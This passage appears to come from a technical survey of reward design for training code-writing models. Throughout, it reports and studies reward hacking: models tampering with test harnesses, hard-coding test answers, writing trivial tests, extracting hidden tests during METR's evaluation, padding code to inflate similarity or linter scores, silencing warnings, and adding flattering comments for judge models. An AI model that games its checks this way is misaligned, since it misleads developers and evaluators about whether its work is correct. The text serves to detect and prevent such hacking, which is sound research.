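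In one set of runs, the system prompt described three ways of defeating the harness. For all four models, the pass rate rose during training under the ordinary harness but stayed near zero under the isolated checker. Forbidding the exploits in some prompts delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. In another set, the prompt mentioned no exploits, but the models had earlier trained on synthetic documents about the execution and testing environment. A gap between the two pass rates appeared in these runs too, and the known exploits accounted for most of it.

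Both sets of runs gave the models information about the exploit and used problems hard enough that honest attempts rarely earned a reward. They show that reinforcement learning readily amplifies an exploit that a model has already been exposed to. They are weaker evidence about how often a model would find an exploit unaided, though the six honest models in Countdown-Code are somewhat reassuring on that question.

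Models can also learn an exploit from another model's code. Hu and colleagues gave other models three to ten submissions from a hacking model as reference material for different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 51.5% of its own submissions with three references and 84.9% with ten. GPT-5.5's rate stayed below 1%.

### Hard-coded answers

A policy that can see the tests may write their answers into its program. Khalifa and colleagues found this when they gave their trained models a different task, writing short Python functions from the HumanEval benchmark. The models could see up to three of each problem's tests. In one problem, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that transforms the numbers in a list and adds them up. Its function returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9], and 0 for everything else, which were the answers to the visible tests.

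Another function had to return the largest divisor of a number, excluding the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are both prime, so the right answer for both was 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1 and explained in a comment that this would make the test pass. The same function could have come from a confused but honest attempt, so passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove hacking.

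To separate the two, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model read each solution and flag answers copied from the tests or constants chosen to satisfy them. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, these are the shares it flagged:

| Model | HumanEval, before any training | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCode problems, after reinforcement learning |
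|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |

The models had not trained on HumanEval, and the method differed from the one the arithmetic task had rewarded. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit proxies. That is plausible, but the prompt may explain some of the behaviour. It told the models, in wording close to the training prompt, that their grade depended only on whether the test function passed, so they may partly have recognised a familiar situation.

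### When the policy writes its own tests

A policy that writes its own tests can learn to make them weak. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash in a two-step task of this kind. The model reads a simple Python problem and writes ten tests. It then writes a program, which the harness runs against those tests.

The model receives separate rewards for writing tests and writing the program. Another language model scores whether each test is valid and correct, and small reward terms encourage the right number of tests and the right format. No term measures how much of the problem the tests cover. The program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code and another 1 if the sandbox (the protected environment that runs the code) fails. The test-writing reward has a weight of only 0.1 relative to the program's reward.

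Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy improved at first, and after roughly 300 to 400 training steps it was writing reasonable programs, though its tests had already become narrower. By about 500 steps it was hacking the reward. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote a test with the already sorted list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], repeated that test ten times, and submitted a function that returns its input unchanged. Later it settled on a more uniform strategy of repeating one test and returning a constant. It received a high measured reward but performed poorly on separate, well-made tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment with ten random seeds.

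The fraction rule did not cause the problem here. When all ten tests are the same, a program passes either all of them or none, so an all-or-nothing rule would have given the same reward.

The length penalty probably contributed. It took between 0.2 and 1.0 from typical answers, while passing the tests could add at most 1.0. A correct program of 300 characters that passes all ten tests earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while a function of 50 characters that returns a constant and passes ten trivial tests earns 0.9. Trivial tests therefore raise the reward both by making success certain and by allowing very short code to pass. Farquhar and colleagues also suspect that the penalty strengthened the behaviour, although in the sorting example, leaving out the call to the sorting function saved only eight characters, or 0.016. They did not train without the penalty, so its share of the effect is unknown.

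One remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes which reward trains each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforces writing tests that make that reward easy to earn. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the score for the tests, so that step earns nothing extra for making the programming step easier. With the same scores available to both, the MONA policy earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary policy but did much better on the separate tests.

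MONA doesn't help with exploits that fit into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues note that the policy could still hard-code the answers to its tests when writing the program. They instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive exists, but it is a poor guide to how often a normally prompted model would follow it.

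### Counting the passes of a model that cheats

Undeserved passes also make finished models harder to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's test suite contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

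METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in a public model using the same agent software. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

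| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The usual method can err in both directions. The model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not cheated, which would make 11.3 hours too low, and any cheating that escaped detection would make it too high. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, hence the enormous interval. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did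 not change its conclusions.)

If a developer gives full reward for every reported pass during training, passes obtained by cheating count as successes, and the policy learns from them.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety on which Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, and Grok reached 78%. Neither set of results is specific to code, and the two figures for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest how much a cheating rate depends on the scenarios.

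### Hidden tests

The simplest fix for hard-coding is to score programs on tests that the policy never sees. For example, a function that always returns 1 as a number's largest proper divisor fails a hidden test with input 4, where the correct answer is 2.

Hidden tests work better with an all-or-nothing rule. In the earlier example, 13 of the 20 tests expect "NO". If the policy can see three of the tests, two of which expect "YES", it can write a program that hard-codes those two answers and prints "NO" for everything else. That program passes 15 tests, so it earns 0.75 under the fraction rule, more than the 0.65 for always printing "NO", but 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

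The evidence for hidden tests comes from using them to detect hacking. In the task that Farquhar and colleagues designed, they revealed that programs with high rewards were poor, and in Khalifa and colleagues' work they helped the judge identify hard-coded answers. Neither group trained a policy on hidden tests. Doing so would very likely reduce hard-coding, since hard-coding the visible answers would no longer be enough to pass, but the size of the reduction has not been measured. The model must also be unable to see the tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions show that a capable model may be able to extract them from a harness that it can probe.

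### Stronger generated tests

Writing good tests by hand for thousands of problems takes a lot of work, so Ye and colleagues automated it with a system called Themis. A language model reads the problem and writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's limits. It then writes a second program that generates typical inputs, edge cases and difficult cases. The validator discards inputs that break the limits, and a known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. This avoids a common source of wrong tests, but the method only works for problems that already have a correct solution.

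Running every generated test on every rollout would be too slow. Themis therefore runs the tests on deliberately faulty programs and keeps a small set that catches as many of these programs as possible, plus some of the longest and shortest inputs. This leaves about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the original number.

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the full set caught 95.6% of faulty programs and the reduced set 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. In the earlier example, where 5% of the policy's programs were correct, the full set would cut the share of passes that went to faulty programs from about two thirds to a little under half. The quality of the generated tests depends on the model that writes them, and those written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder caught 88.5%, slightly fewer than the originals.

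Ye and colleagues then trained four 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO, once with TACO's original tests and once with the reduced sets. The scores average three benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Original tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

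In four comparisons, models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than those trained with the originals. The differences are small, but all four favored the stronger tests, so chance is a less likely explanation than it was for the single KodCode comparison. The paper gives an average of 56.7 for Qwen2.5-7B with Themis tests, but the three benchmark scores behind it average 53.9.

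These results concern ordinary mistakes, because the faulty programs used to select the tests and measure the detection rate came from models imitating programmers who get things wrong. A policy trained for long enough against a fixed set of tests might find errors that those programs don't contain. Better tests also don't stop a program from interfering with the test harness.

### Isolating the harness

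The remedy for interference is to keep the measurement out of the program's reach. Khalifa and colleagues recommend separating the files a model may edit from a checker that it can only read. Every hack they observed in their task involved editing something other than the answer, so rejecting such edits would have blocked them all. They mention that simply comparing the files before and after would detect these edits, which also makes it possible to penalise the policy for tampering.

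The isolated checker that Hu and colleagues used for auditing goes further. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function directly, and compares the answer with the expected one itself, without ever loading the testing framework or the model's configuration files. This blocked all three exploits, but hard-coded answers still passed because the checker used the same test inputs. Hard-coded answers account for most of the passes that the Qwen models recorded under this checker, so isolation needs to be combined with hidden tests.

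Removing examples of cheating from the supervised data can also help. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating answers, which made up 1.2% of the data, and repeated the reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero even though the loophole was still open, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. However, their filter could check the true answers exactly, while a developer working on ordinary code would have to rely on hidden tests or a judge. Telling the model not to tamper with the test worked less well. Hacking fell, but the true reward settled near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one.

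Neither team trained a policy with an isolated harness, so the argument for isolation is based on the exploits it blocks by design. In Hu and colleagues' runs where the prompts described the exploits, almost no program passed the isolated checker at any point in training. These results suggest that if that checker had supplied the reward, most groups of sampled programs would have contained only failures, and the policy would have learned almost nothing. When problems are this hard, a developer who secures the harness still needs to add easier problems, start with a stronger model, or use another score that distinguishes between failed programs.

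## Rewards for resembling a reference solution

A similarity score can distinguish between failed programs without running them, as long as the training data includes a reference solution to each problem. But a wrong program that closely resembles the reference can score higher than a correct one that looks nothing like it.

### What the scores compare

The simplest scores treat code as text. One is edit similarity, the character-level measure from the completion experiments. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at runs of one to four tokens. Let $p_n$ be the share of the generated program's $n$-token runs that also occur in the reference. Then

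$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty $BP$ equals 1 if the program is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ if it is shorter, where $r$ is the reference's length and $c$ is the program's length. Without this penalty, a policy could score well by writing only a few tokens that are likely to match the reference.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a mixture of text and structure:

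$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{weight} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{ast} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{df}$$

The second term counts single tokens only and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The last two are the syntax-tree match and the data-flow match. PPOCoder's reward leaves out the text terms and uses only these two. With $\hat{y}$ for the generated program and $y$ for the reference, Shojaee and colleagues define them as

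$$R_{ast} = \frac{\text{Count}(AST_{\hat{y}} \cap AST_{y})}{\text{Count}(AST_{y})} \qquad R_{dfg} = \frac{\text{Count}(G_{\hat{y}} \cap G_{y})}{\text{Count}(G_{y})}$$

where $AST$ stands for a program's sub-trees and $G$ for the edges of its data-flow graph.

The structural scores ignore variable names, which is sometimes desirable. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a correct program differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. BLEU gives it 75.71 out of 100, while both structural scores give it 100. In another example, a function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable. BLEU gives it 95.47 and the syntax-tree match gives it 100, so only the data-flow match detects the mistake.

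### Surplus code costs very little

Both of PPOCoder's formulas divide by the size of the reference alone. Take this reference, which adds the whole numbers up to `n`:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

Its syntax tree has 15 sub-trees. Counting only assignments, its data flow has three edges: `i` gets its value from `n`, and `s` gets its value from `i` and from its own earlier value. Now suppose the policy writes the same function with one extra line at the top:

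```python
def total(n):
    return 0
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

This function always returns 0 and never reaches the loop. The extra line changes the three sub-trees that enclose it, but the other 12 still match, for a score of 0.8. All three data-flow edges match, for a score of 1, because the analysis doesn't run the code. The useless function therefore earns 1.8 of the 2 available points.

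Adding code outside the function lowers the score even less. If the policy writes the reference exactly and appends ten unused functions of the same size, only the outermost sub-tree changes, so the syntax-tree score is 14/15, or 0.93, the same as with one unused function. A formula that divided twice the number of matches by the combined size of both programs would give about 0.16 with ten unused functions.

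The policy can't see the reference, so it can't paste it in after a `return`. It could still pad its programs with common patterns, such as a loop that updates a running total, because each pattern might match something and an unmatched one barely lowers the score. Shojaee and colleagues describe no guard against this in their appendix. Their matching procedure removes a matched piece only from the reference's list, so, read literally, it lets one `return` statement in the generated program match several identical ones in the reference. The KL penalty and a maximum length of 400 tokens, or 512 for program synthesis, limit padding.

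There is no sign that PPOCoder's policy padded its code, but CodeBLEU would be a poor way to detect padding. Padding raises the structural half of CodeBLEU and lowers BLEU, which divides by the length of the generated program, so the total might hardly change. The stable CodeBLEU scores in the translation experiments are therefore only weak evidence against padding. The increase in translated functions that passed tests is better evidence.

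### A wrong near-copy and a correct alternative

Two more attempts at the same problem show both kinds of error. The first copies the reference but writes `s = s - i`, so it returns −6 for `n = 3` when the answer is 6. The second uses a different algorithm and is correct:

```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Working out the scores by hand gives:

| Score | Near-copy with the wrong operator | Correct formula |
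|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Syntax-tree match | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Data-flow match | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CodeBLEU, all weights 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| CodeBLEU, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

(Real data-flow tools also link each use of a variable to the place that set it, so they would give the formula a little credit.)

The near-copy gets full marks on both structural scores. Ren and colleagues drop the leaves of the tree before matching to ignore names, but in the parser they use, operators such as `+` and `-` are leaves too. The data flow doesn't change either, since `s` still depends on `s` and `i`. Shojaee and colleagues adopt the same matching mechanism. They argue correctly that it would catch a missing operator, because that changes the shape of the tree, but replacing an operator with the wrong one doesn't change the shape.

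The last row of the table uses the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend for general use because they agreed best overall with human ratings. For this pair, those weights make the ranking slightly worse. In PPOCoder's sum, the near-copy would score higher than the correct program even after losing points for the failed test.

### How well similarity tracks correctness

Ren and colleagues reported correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings, but these correlations compare whole systems. For generating Java methods from descriptions, the correlation can be reproduced from the average scores of four systems, so it rests on four data points. It shows that better systems have higher average CodeBLEU, but GRPO needs the better programs to score higher among several written for the same prompt.

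Similarity scores are coarse even for comparing systems. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, had developers grade generated code and compared the grades with six similarity metrics. On a set of Python one-liners, no metric could reliably identify the model that people preferred when the scores differed by less than five points out of 100. They also describe a case where every program from model A has a BLEU score of 50, while half of model B's programs score 0 and the other half 100. Both models average 50, so a similarity reward used in training would not favor either one. Yet model B may be right half the time and model A never, because a wrong program can score close to 50. One snippet that failed to join a list of strings, and also got the list wrong, scored 48.

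Studies that compare scores with test results find a weak relationship. *CodeJudge* (2024) measures it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Benchmark | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 0.306 | 0.362 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.072 | 0.173 |
| APPS | 0.035 | 0.135 |

CodeBLEU beats BLEU on all three benchmarks but is nearly useless on APPS, which PPOCoder trained on for program synthesis. Program length may be part of the reason, since *CodeScore* (2023) reports that CodeBLEU's correlation with correctness falls as programs get longer.

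Similarity scores are also often poor indicators of correctness for newer models and other kinds of code. In *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programs, two models with very low pass rates still had CodeBLEU scores of 0.47 to 0.50, while most models scored between 0.45 and 0.58. *PCEval* (2026) covers code for Arduino boards. On one of its tasks, GPT-4.1's working programs averaged 0.53 and its failing programs 0.52. A wrong pin number stops the device from working but barely affects the score. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) tested source code that a model had reconstructed from assembly. Programs with similarity scores above 0.9 frequently behaved wrongly, and those with scores below 0.7 often behaved correctly.

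All these correlations come from models that weren't trained on the score being tested. Training on a score favours whatever raises it, including near-copies and padding, so the correlations could well weaken during a run.

### The case for similarity rewards

A nearly correct program and a hopeless one can both fail the same tests. Evtikhiev and colleagues illustrate this with the task of removing `None` values from a dictionary. One attempt rebuilds the dictionary with a slightly wrong filter, and another just lists the dictionary's values. Both fail, but a programmer could fix the first in seconds. If the first scores higher on similarity to the reference solution, the policy gets useful guidance from a group of attempts that all failed.

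Similarity is also quick to compute. *CodeScore* reports that its neural network predicts test results in about a thousandth of the time it takes to run the tests. Matching text or syntax trees needs neither a neural network nor a sandbox.

Masud and colleagues point out that code completion often produces fragments that can't be run, and that security fixes often lack reliable tests. They recommend similarity or retrieval scores as the main reward in both cases. Evtikhiev and colleagues similarly note that for new languages and domains, someone would first have to write the tests.

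Another advantage of a similarity reward over tests is that scoring never runs the generated code. The policy has no harness to tamper with and no test answers to hard-code. It can raise the score only by predicting more of what the reference contains or by exploiting the similarity formula.

### SWE-RL

The best evidence that such a reward can work on real software comes from Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*. They wanted to train a model to fix bugs in real GitHub repositories. Running tests for thousands of different repositories is expensive, and many have no environment in which the code will run. They therefore used the fix that human developers had merged, known as the patch, as the reference. The reward is

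$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{patch}_{pred}, \text{patch}_{human}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Python's standard `difflib` library computes the similarity. It finds matching blocks of text, doubles their total length, and divides by the combined length of the two patches. Padding therefore lowers this score. A patch that contains the whole human patch plus an equal amount of extra text scores 0.67 instead of 1.

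The training run used GRPO on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. Each prompt contained the issue description and the full text of the relevant files. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues with tests. At the time, this was the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

That figure owes something to tests. For each issue, the system generated 500 patches and used up to 30 generated tests to choose one. A second experiment isolates the model's own ability by giving it the right files and a single attempt:

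| Model | Correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Same model, majority vote over 20 samples | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| After supervised training | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over the original model probably comes from better formatting. Dividing the last column by the one before it shows that the original model solved about 44% of the issues for which it produced a valid edit, and the final model about 36%, though the original may have produced valid edits mainly on easier issues. The comparison with supervised training is more informative because the formatting rates are nearly equal. The model trained with the similarity reward scored 5.2 points higher, which is 26 more issues solved. This advantage is real but modest, and it was measured with tests that the reward never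 used.

The policy also didn't get worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval+, which tests short functions, its score rose from 76.2 to 79.9, while supervised training lowered it to 73.2.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version that received a reward of 1 for reproducing the human patch exactly and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. It learned the format about as well but repaired fewer bugs, and its average reward was still near zero at the end of training. Partial credit for similar patches therefore helped the model learn to repair bugs. They did not train on the same issues with tests as the reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance is lost by rewarding similarity instead of running tests. They acknowledge that rewarding similarity may discourage the model from exploring correct fixes that look different from the human patch.

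Several features of SWE-RL's setup probably helped. A bug fix has to fit into existing code, which leaves less room for a different algorithm than an empty file does. Ren and colleagues offer some support for this. On a bug-fixing task, they found a correlation of 0.999 between exact match with the reference and human ratings, though over only three systems. They attribute this to there usually being one way to make the repair. SWE-RL also started from a capable model and compared patches, which leave out most of the code that didn't need to change.

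### Security fixes

Comparing patches matters because a score on the whole function rewards leaving the bug in place. In the bug-fixing task that Ren and colleagues used, the weakest system reproduced the right fix 3% of the time, and people rated its output 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. It still had a BLEU score of 90 and a CodeBLEU score of 81, presumably because most of each function was already right.

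SecRepair, a system for repairing vulnerable code, may have this problem. According to Masud and colleagues, its reward combines CodeBLEU with BERTScore, which compares a language model's vectors for each token so that different words with similar meanings can match. Suppose a vulnerable function has 40 lines and the reference fix adds a two-line length check. If all lines are about equally long, the unchanged function has a BLEU score of roughly 0.95. A correct fix that adds two completely different lines also scores roughly 0.95, so the text score doesn't reward it over leaving the function vulnerable.

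BERTScore is unlikely to solve this problem. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) reports that BERTScore and a version adapted to code both correlate only weakly with passing tests. SecRepair's reward would do little to discourage its policy from leaving vulnerabilities in place, though none of this shows that the policy learned to do so.

*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes SeCuRepair, a more recent system with a confusingly similar name. Its reward combines BLEU, syntax-tree and data-flow matches with a comparison of control flow, meaning the order in which statements can run. The main measure of success is CodeBLEU, which contains three of those four parts, so training would be expected to raise the CodeBLEU score whether or not the repairs work. The researchers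 also had four experts evaluate 309 repairs, which is a more informative check because training on the reward cannot directly raise the experts' verdicts.

A similarity score can also protect another score from reward hacking. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trains a policy against a model that detects vulnerabilities, and notes that such a model would always classify empty code as safe. The reward therefore includes a length score and a syntax-tree similarity score, so that deleting the program does not increase the total reward. These two scores are less suited to catching a small edit that preserves the program's structure but breaks its behavior.

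## Rewards for style, static analysis and judged quality

Developers score readability, security and ease of maintenance in three ways. Static analysers, such as linters, inspect the code without running it. Length and complexity measures count characters, statements or branches. A judging model, usually a large language model, grades the code. A policy can raise all of these scores without making the program more correct.

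### Diluting the faults that Pylint finds

Pylint is a linter for Python. It sorts its messages into conventions, refactoring suggestions, warnings, errors (probable bugs) and fatal errors that stop the analysis. Pylint's *Standard Checkers*, the documentation for its settings, gives this default score:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 10 - 10 \cdot \frac{5E + W + R + C}{S}\right)$$

Here $E$, $W$, $R$ and $C$ are the numbers of errors, warnings, refactoring suggestions and convention messages, and $S$ is the number of statements. A fatal error sets the score to 0.

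Dividing by $S$ makes long and short programs comparable, but it also lets a policy dilute faults by adding harmless code:

| Faults in the program | Score with 10 statements | Score after adding 30 clean statements |
|---|---|---|
| Two warnings | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| One error | 5.0 | 8.75 |
| Two errors | 0 | 7.5 |

The extra statements don't have to do anything useful. Pylint flags unused variables and unreachable code, but a program can create a list and append zeros to it 29 times without triggering either check. If the four rollouts in a GRPO group are identical except that one has this padding, the padded one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct program in a group of four would get.

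Pylint flags functions with more than 50 statements, but this adds only one message. If the program with two warnings grows to 100 statements in a single function, it has three messages and scores 9.7, higher than before.

Because Pylint's score cannot fall below zero, ten-statement programs with two errors and with five errors both score 0. Fixing three of the five errors therefore doesn't raise the score, but padding the program with enough extra statements can. An older version of Pylint allowed negative scores.

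Dilution follows from the formula. How often trained policies exploit it is unclear.

### Suppressing the warnings

A program can also turn off Pylint's checks with comments. Pylint's *Messages control* explains that a comment such as `# pylint: disable=no-member` silences a check for one line, a block or a whole function, and that `all` stands for every check. If the program with two warnings in ten statements suppresses both, its score rises from 8.0 to 10 although the code is otherwise unchanged.

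Pylint can report that a comment has suppressed a message, but this notice is off by default, according to Pylint's *suppressed-message / I0020*. Turning it on doesn't change the score, because the notice is informational and the default formula gives informational messages no weight. A designer can edit the formula to penalize these notices, or remove the suppression comments before scoring.

Removing the suppression comments would penalise correct code when a linter raises a false alarm, because programmers use these comments to silence false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model handles warnings from SonarQube, another static analyser. The system tells the model to suppress warnings that it has classified as false alarms, and in Java a single `//NOSONAR` comment silences every warning on its line. A policy in training could write the same comment to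 hide a real fault. These documents show that the loophole exists, but they aren't evidence that policies use it.

### Length and complexity

A length penalty discourages padding, but it penalizes an empty program least. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, where the policy wrote its own tests, the per-character penalty probably made returning a constant more rewarding. A minimum length rules out empty answers, but the policy can meet it with filler.

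Complexity limits are easy to meet by moving code around. By default, Pylint flags a function with more than 12 branches or more than five levels of nested blocks. A policy can remove the branch message by splitting a function with 20 branches into two functions with ten each. Sometimes this makes the code easier to read, which is why the limit exists, but the message also disappears when the split makes no sense. Cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points plus one, has the same weakness when a tool measures it separately for each function.

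A linter score can also act as a length penalty. Yang and colleagues trained models to write React applications and scored the code with ESLint, a JavaScript linter. They subtracted 0.5 for each fatal error, 0.1 for each ordinary error and 0.02 for each warning, without dividing by the size of the program. Under this rule, a model can't dilute faults by padding its code, but every additional line is another chance to lose points. A complete application with ten warnings scores 0.2 lower than a skeleton with no faults.

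### Deleting the code that might be flagged

Deleting functionality is a documented way to exploit a quality reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReaL, which trains a policy on both static analysis and tests. Its quality reward is 1 if a detector finds no problems and 0 otherwise, so diluting problems with extra clean code doesn't raise it. In early experiments with only this reward, the policy learned to write empty code or only comments.

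ReaL therefore combines the quality reward with the fraction of tests passed:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{quality} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{function}$$

A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead.

For security, the detector checks whether user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without passing through a safeguard. For maintainability, Yao and colleagues used MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models of three sizes. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model and show the percentage of test tasks on which the program passed. SafeSQL consists of database tasks, and APPS+ is a filtered part of APPS with maintainability checks.

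| Training reward | SafeSQL: tests | SafeSQL: detector | SafeSQL: both | APPS+: tests | APPS+: detector | APPS+: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Detector only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Tests and detector | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

The second row is a good reason to include a quality reward. Training on tests alone made the SafeSQL programs more correct, but the share that passed the security check fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. The tests did not penalize programs for pasting user input straight into a query.

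Training on the detector alone did not destroy the 7-billion-parameter model's ability to program, so a policy doesn't always learn to write empty code. But on APPS+, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, passed the detector 99.8% of the time while its success rate on the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

The detector scores need some caution because the same kind of detector supplied the training reward. A perfect score on SafeSQL means that the detector found no flaws, and it uses heuristics to recognise safeguards. The same problem affects a comparison in which Yao and colleagues replaced the detector with tests written to expose security flaws. On SecCodePLT+, a broader set of security tasks, 82.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs passed the detector when the model was trained with the detector, compared with 47.0% when it was trained with the security tests. The detector-trained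 model had an obvious advantage on that measure, but it also passed more of the functional tests (75.6% against 63.4%), where the detector gave it no such advantage.

Type checks also have loopholes. In one of ReaL's examples, a temperature converter declares the temperature as text and then does arithmetic with it, so MyPy reports an error. The right fix is to declare the temperature as a number. Declaring it as `Any`, which makes MyPy accept every type, would also remove the error, but the program would still crash if someone passed it text. This exploit follows from how MyPy works, but the ReaL experiments don't show a policy using it.

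### Scores from a judging model

A judge can assess things that are hard to turn into rules, such as whether a variable name is informative. An early system that used one in training is FALCON, which Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *FALCON*, built around this reward:

$$R = \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma C + \delta E$$

$T$ is feedback from unit tests, $S$ is style, $C$ is complexity and $E$ is feedback on the types of error the model makes. A language model scores style and complexity. The style score ranges from −1 to 2 and enters the reward directly. FALCON scores compiling and passing tests in steps from −1 to 1, a scheme it takes from CodeRL. Unless style has a smaller weight, it can therefore change the reward more than correctness can.

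With CodeT5 as the policy, FALCON solved 3.50% of APPS problems in one attempt, compared with 3.27% for the next best reinforcement learning method tested. Li, He and colleagues also evaluated a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on a benchmark of coding preferences. It improved noticeably on style and complexity, and less on following instructions. This pattern could come from better code or from a policy that had only learned what graders like.

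The FALCON experiments don't isolate the effect of the style score. They compare FALCON with and without its "short-term memory", which combines test, style and complexity feedback. Adding this memory to the original CodeT5 raised the share of APPS problems solved from 1.12% to 2.70%, but the test feedback alone might account for most of the gain.

A judge that reads the source code also reads the comments, so a policy could write "handles all edge cases" above a function that handles none. If such comments raised the grade even slightly on average, training would reinforce them. Some designs count the judge's score only after the tests pass, so a flattering comment can't raise the reward of a program that fails them. The incentive to write such comments follows from the set-up, but the FALCON and ReaL results don't measure how strongly policies respond to it.

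A judge's input affects how its score can be manipulated. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as two judges for their React applications. The first received the user's request and the source code, and graded the code from 0 to 10 on whether its syntax was valid, whether it did the task and how the result would probably look. Its prompt included an instruction to score impartially, but none to disregard claims in comments. The second judge received only the request and a screenshot, so comments in the source code can't influence it, though text displayed on the page might.

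Yang and colleagues also had the screenshot judge identify the lines of code responsible for visual defects. Doing this in a single call meant giving the judge the screenshot and the code together. At full weight, the compile rate ended training 23.6 percentage points below its peak. Reducing the weight to 0.2 cut the fall to 10.8 points. In a third version, the judge scored the screenshot first and received the code only in a second call that could not change the score, and the compile rate fell 2.0 points. They attribute the difference to noise and to bias from including the code. Most of their configurations ran only once, but the 23.6-point fall is large enough to take seriously.

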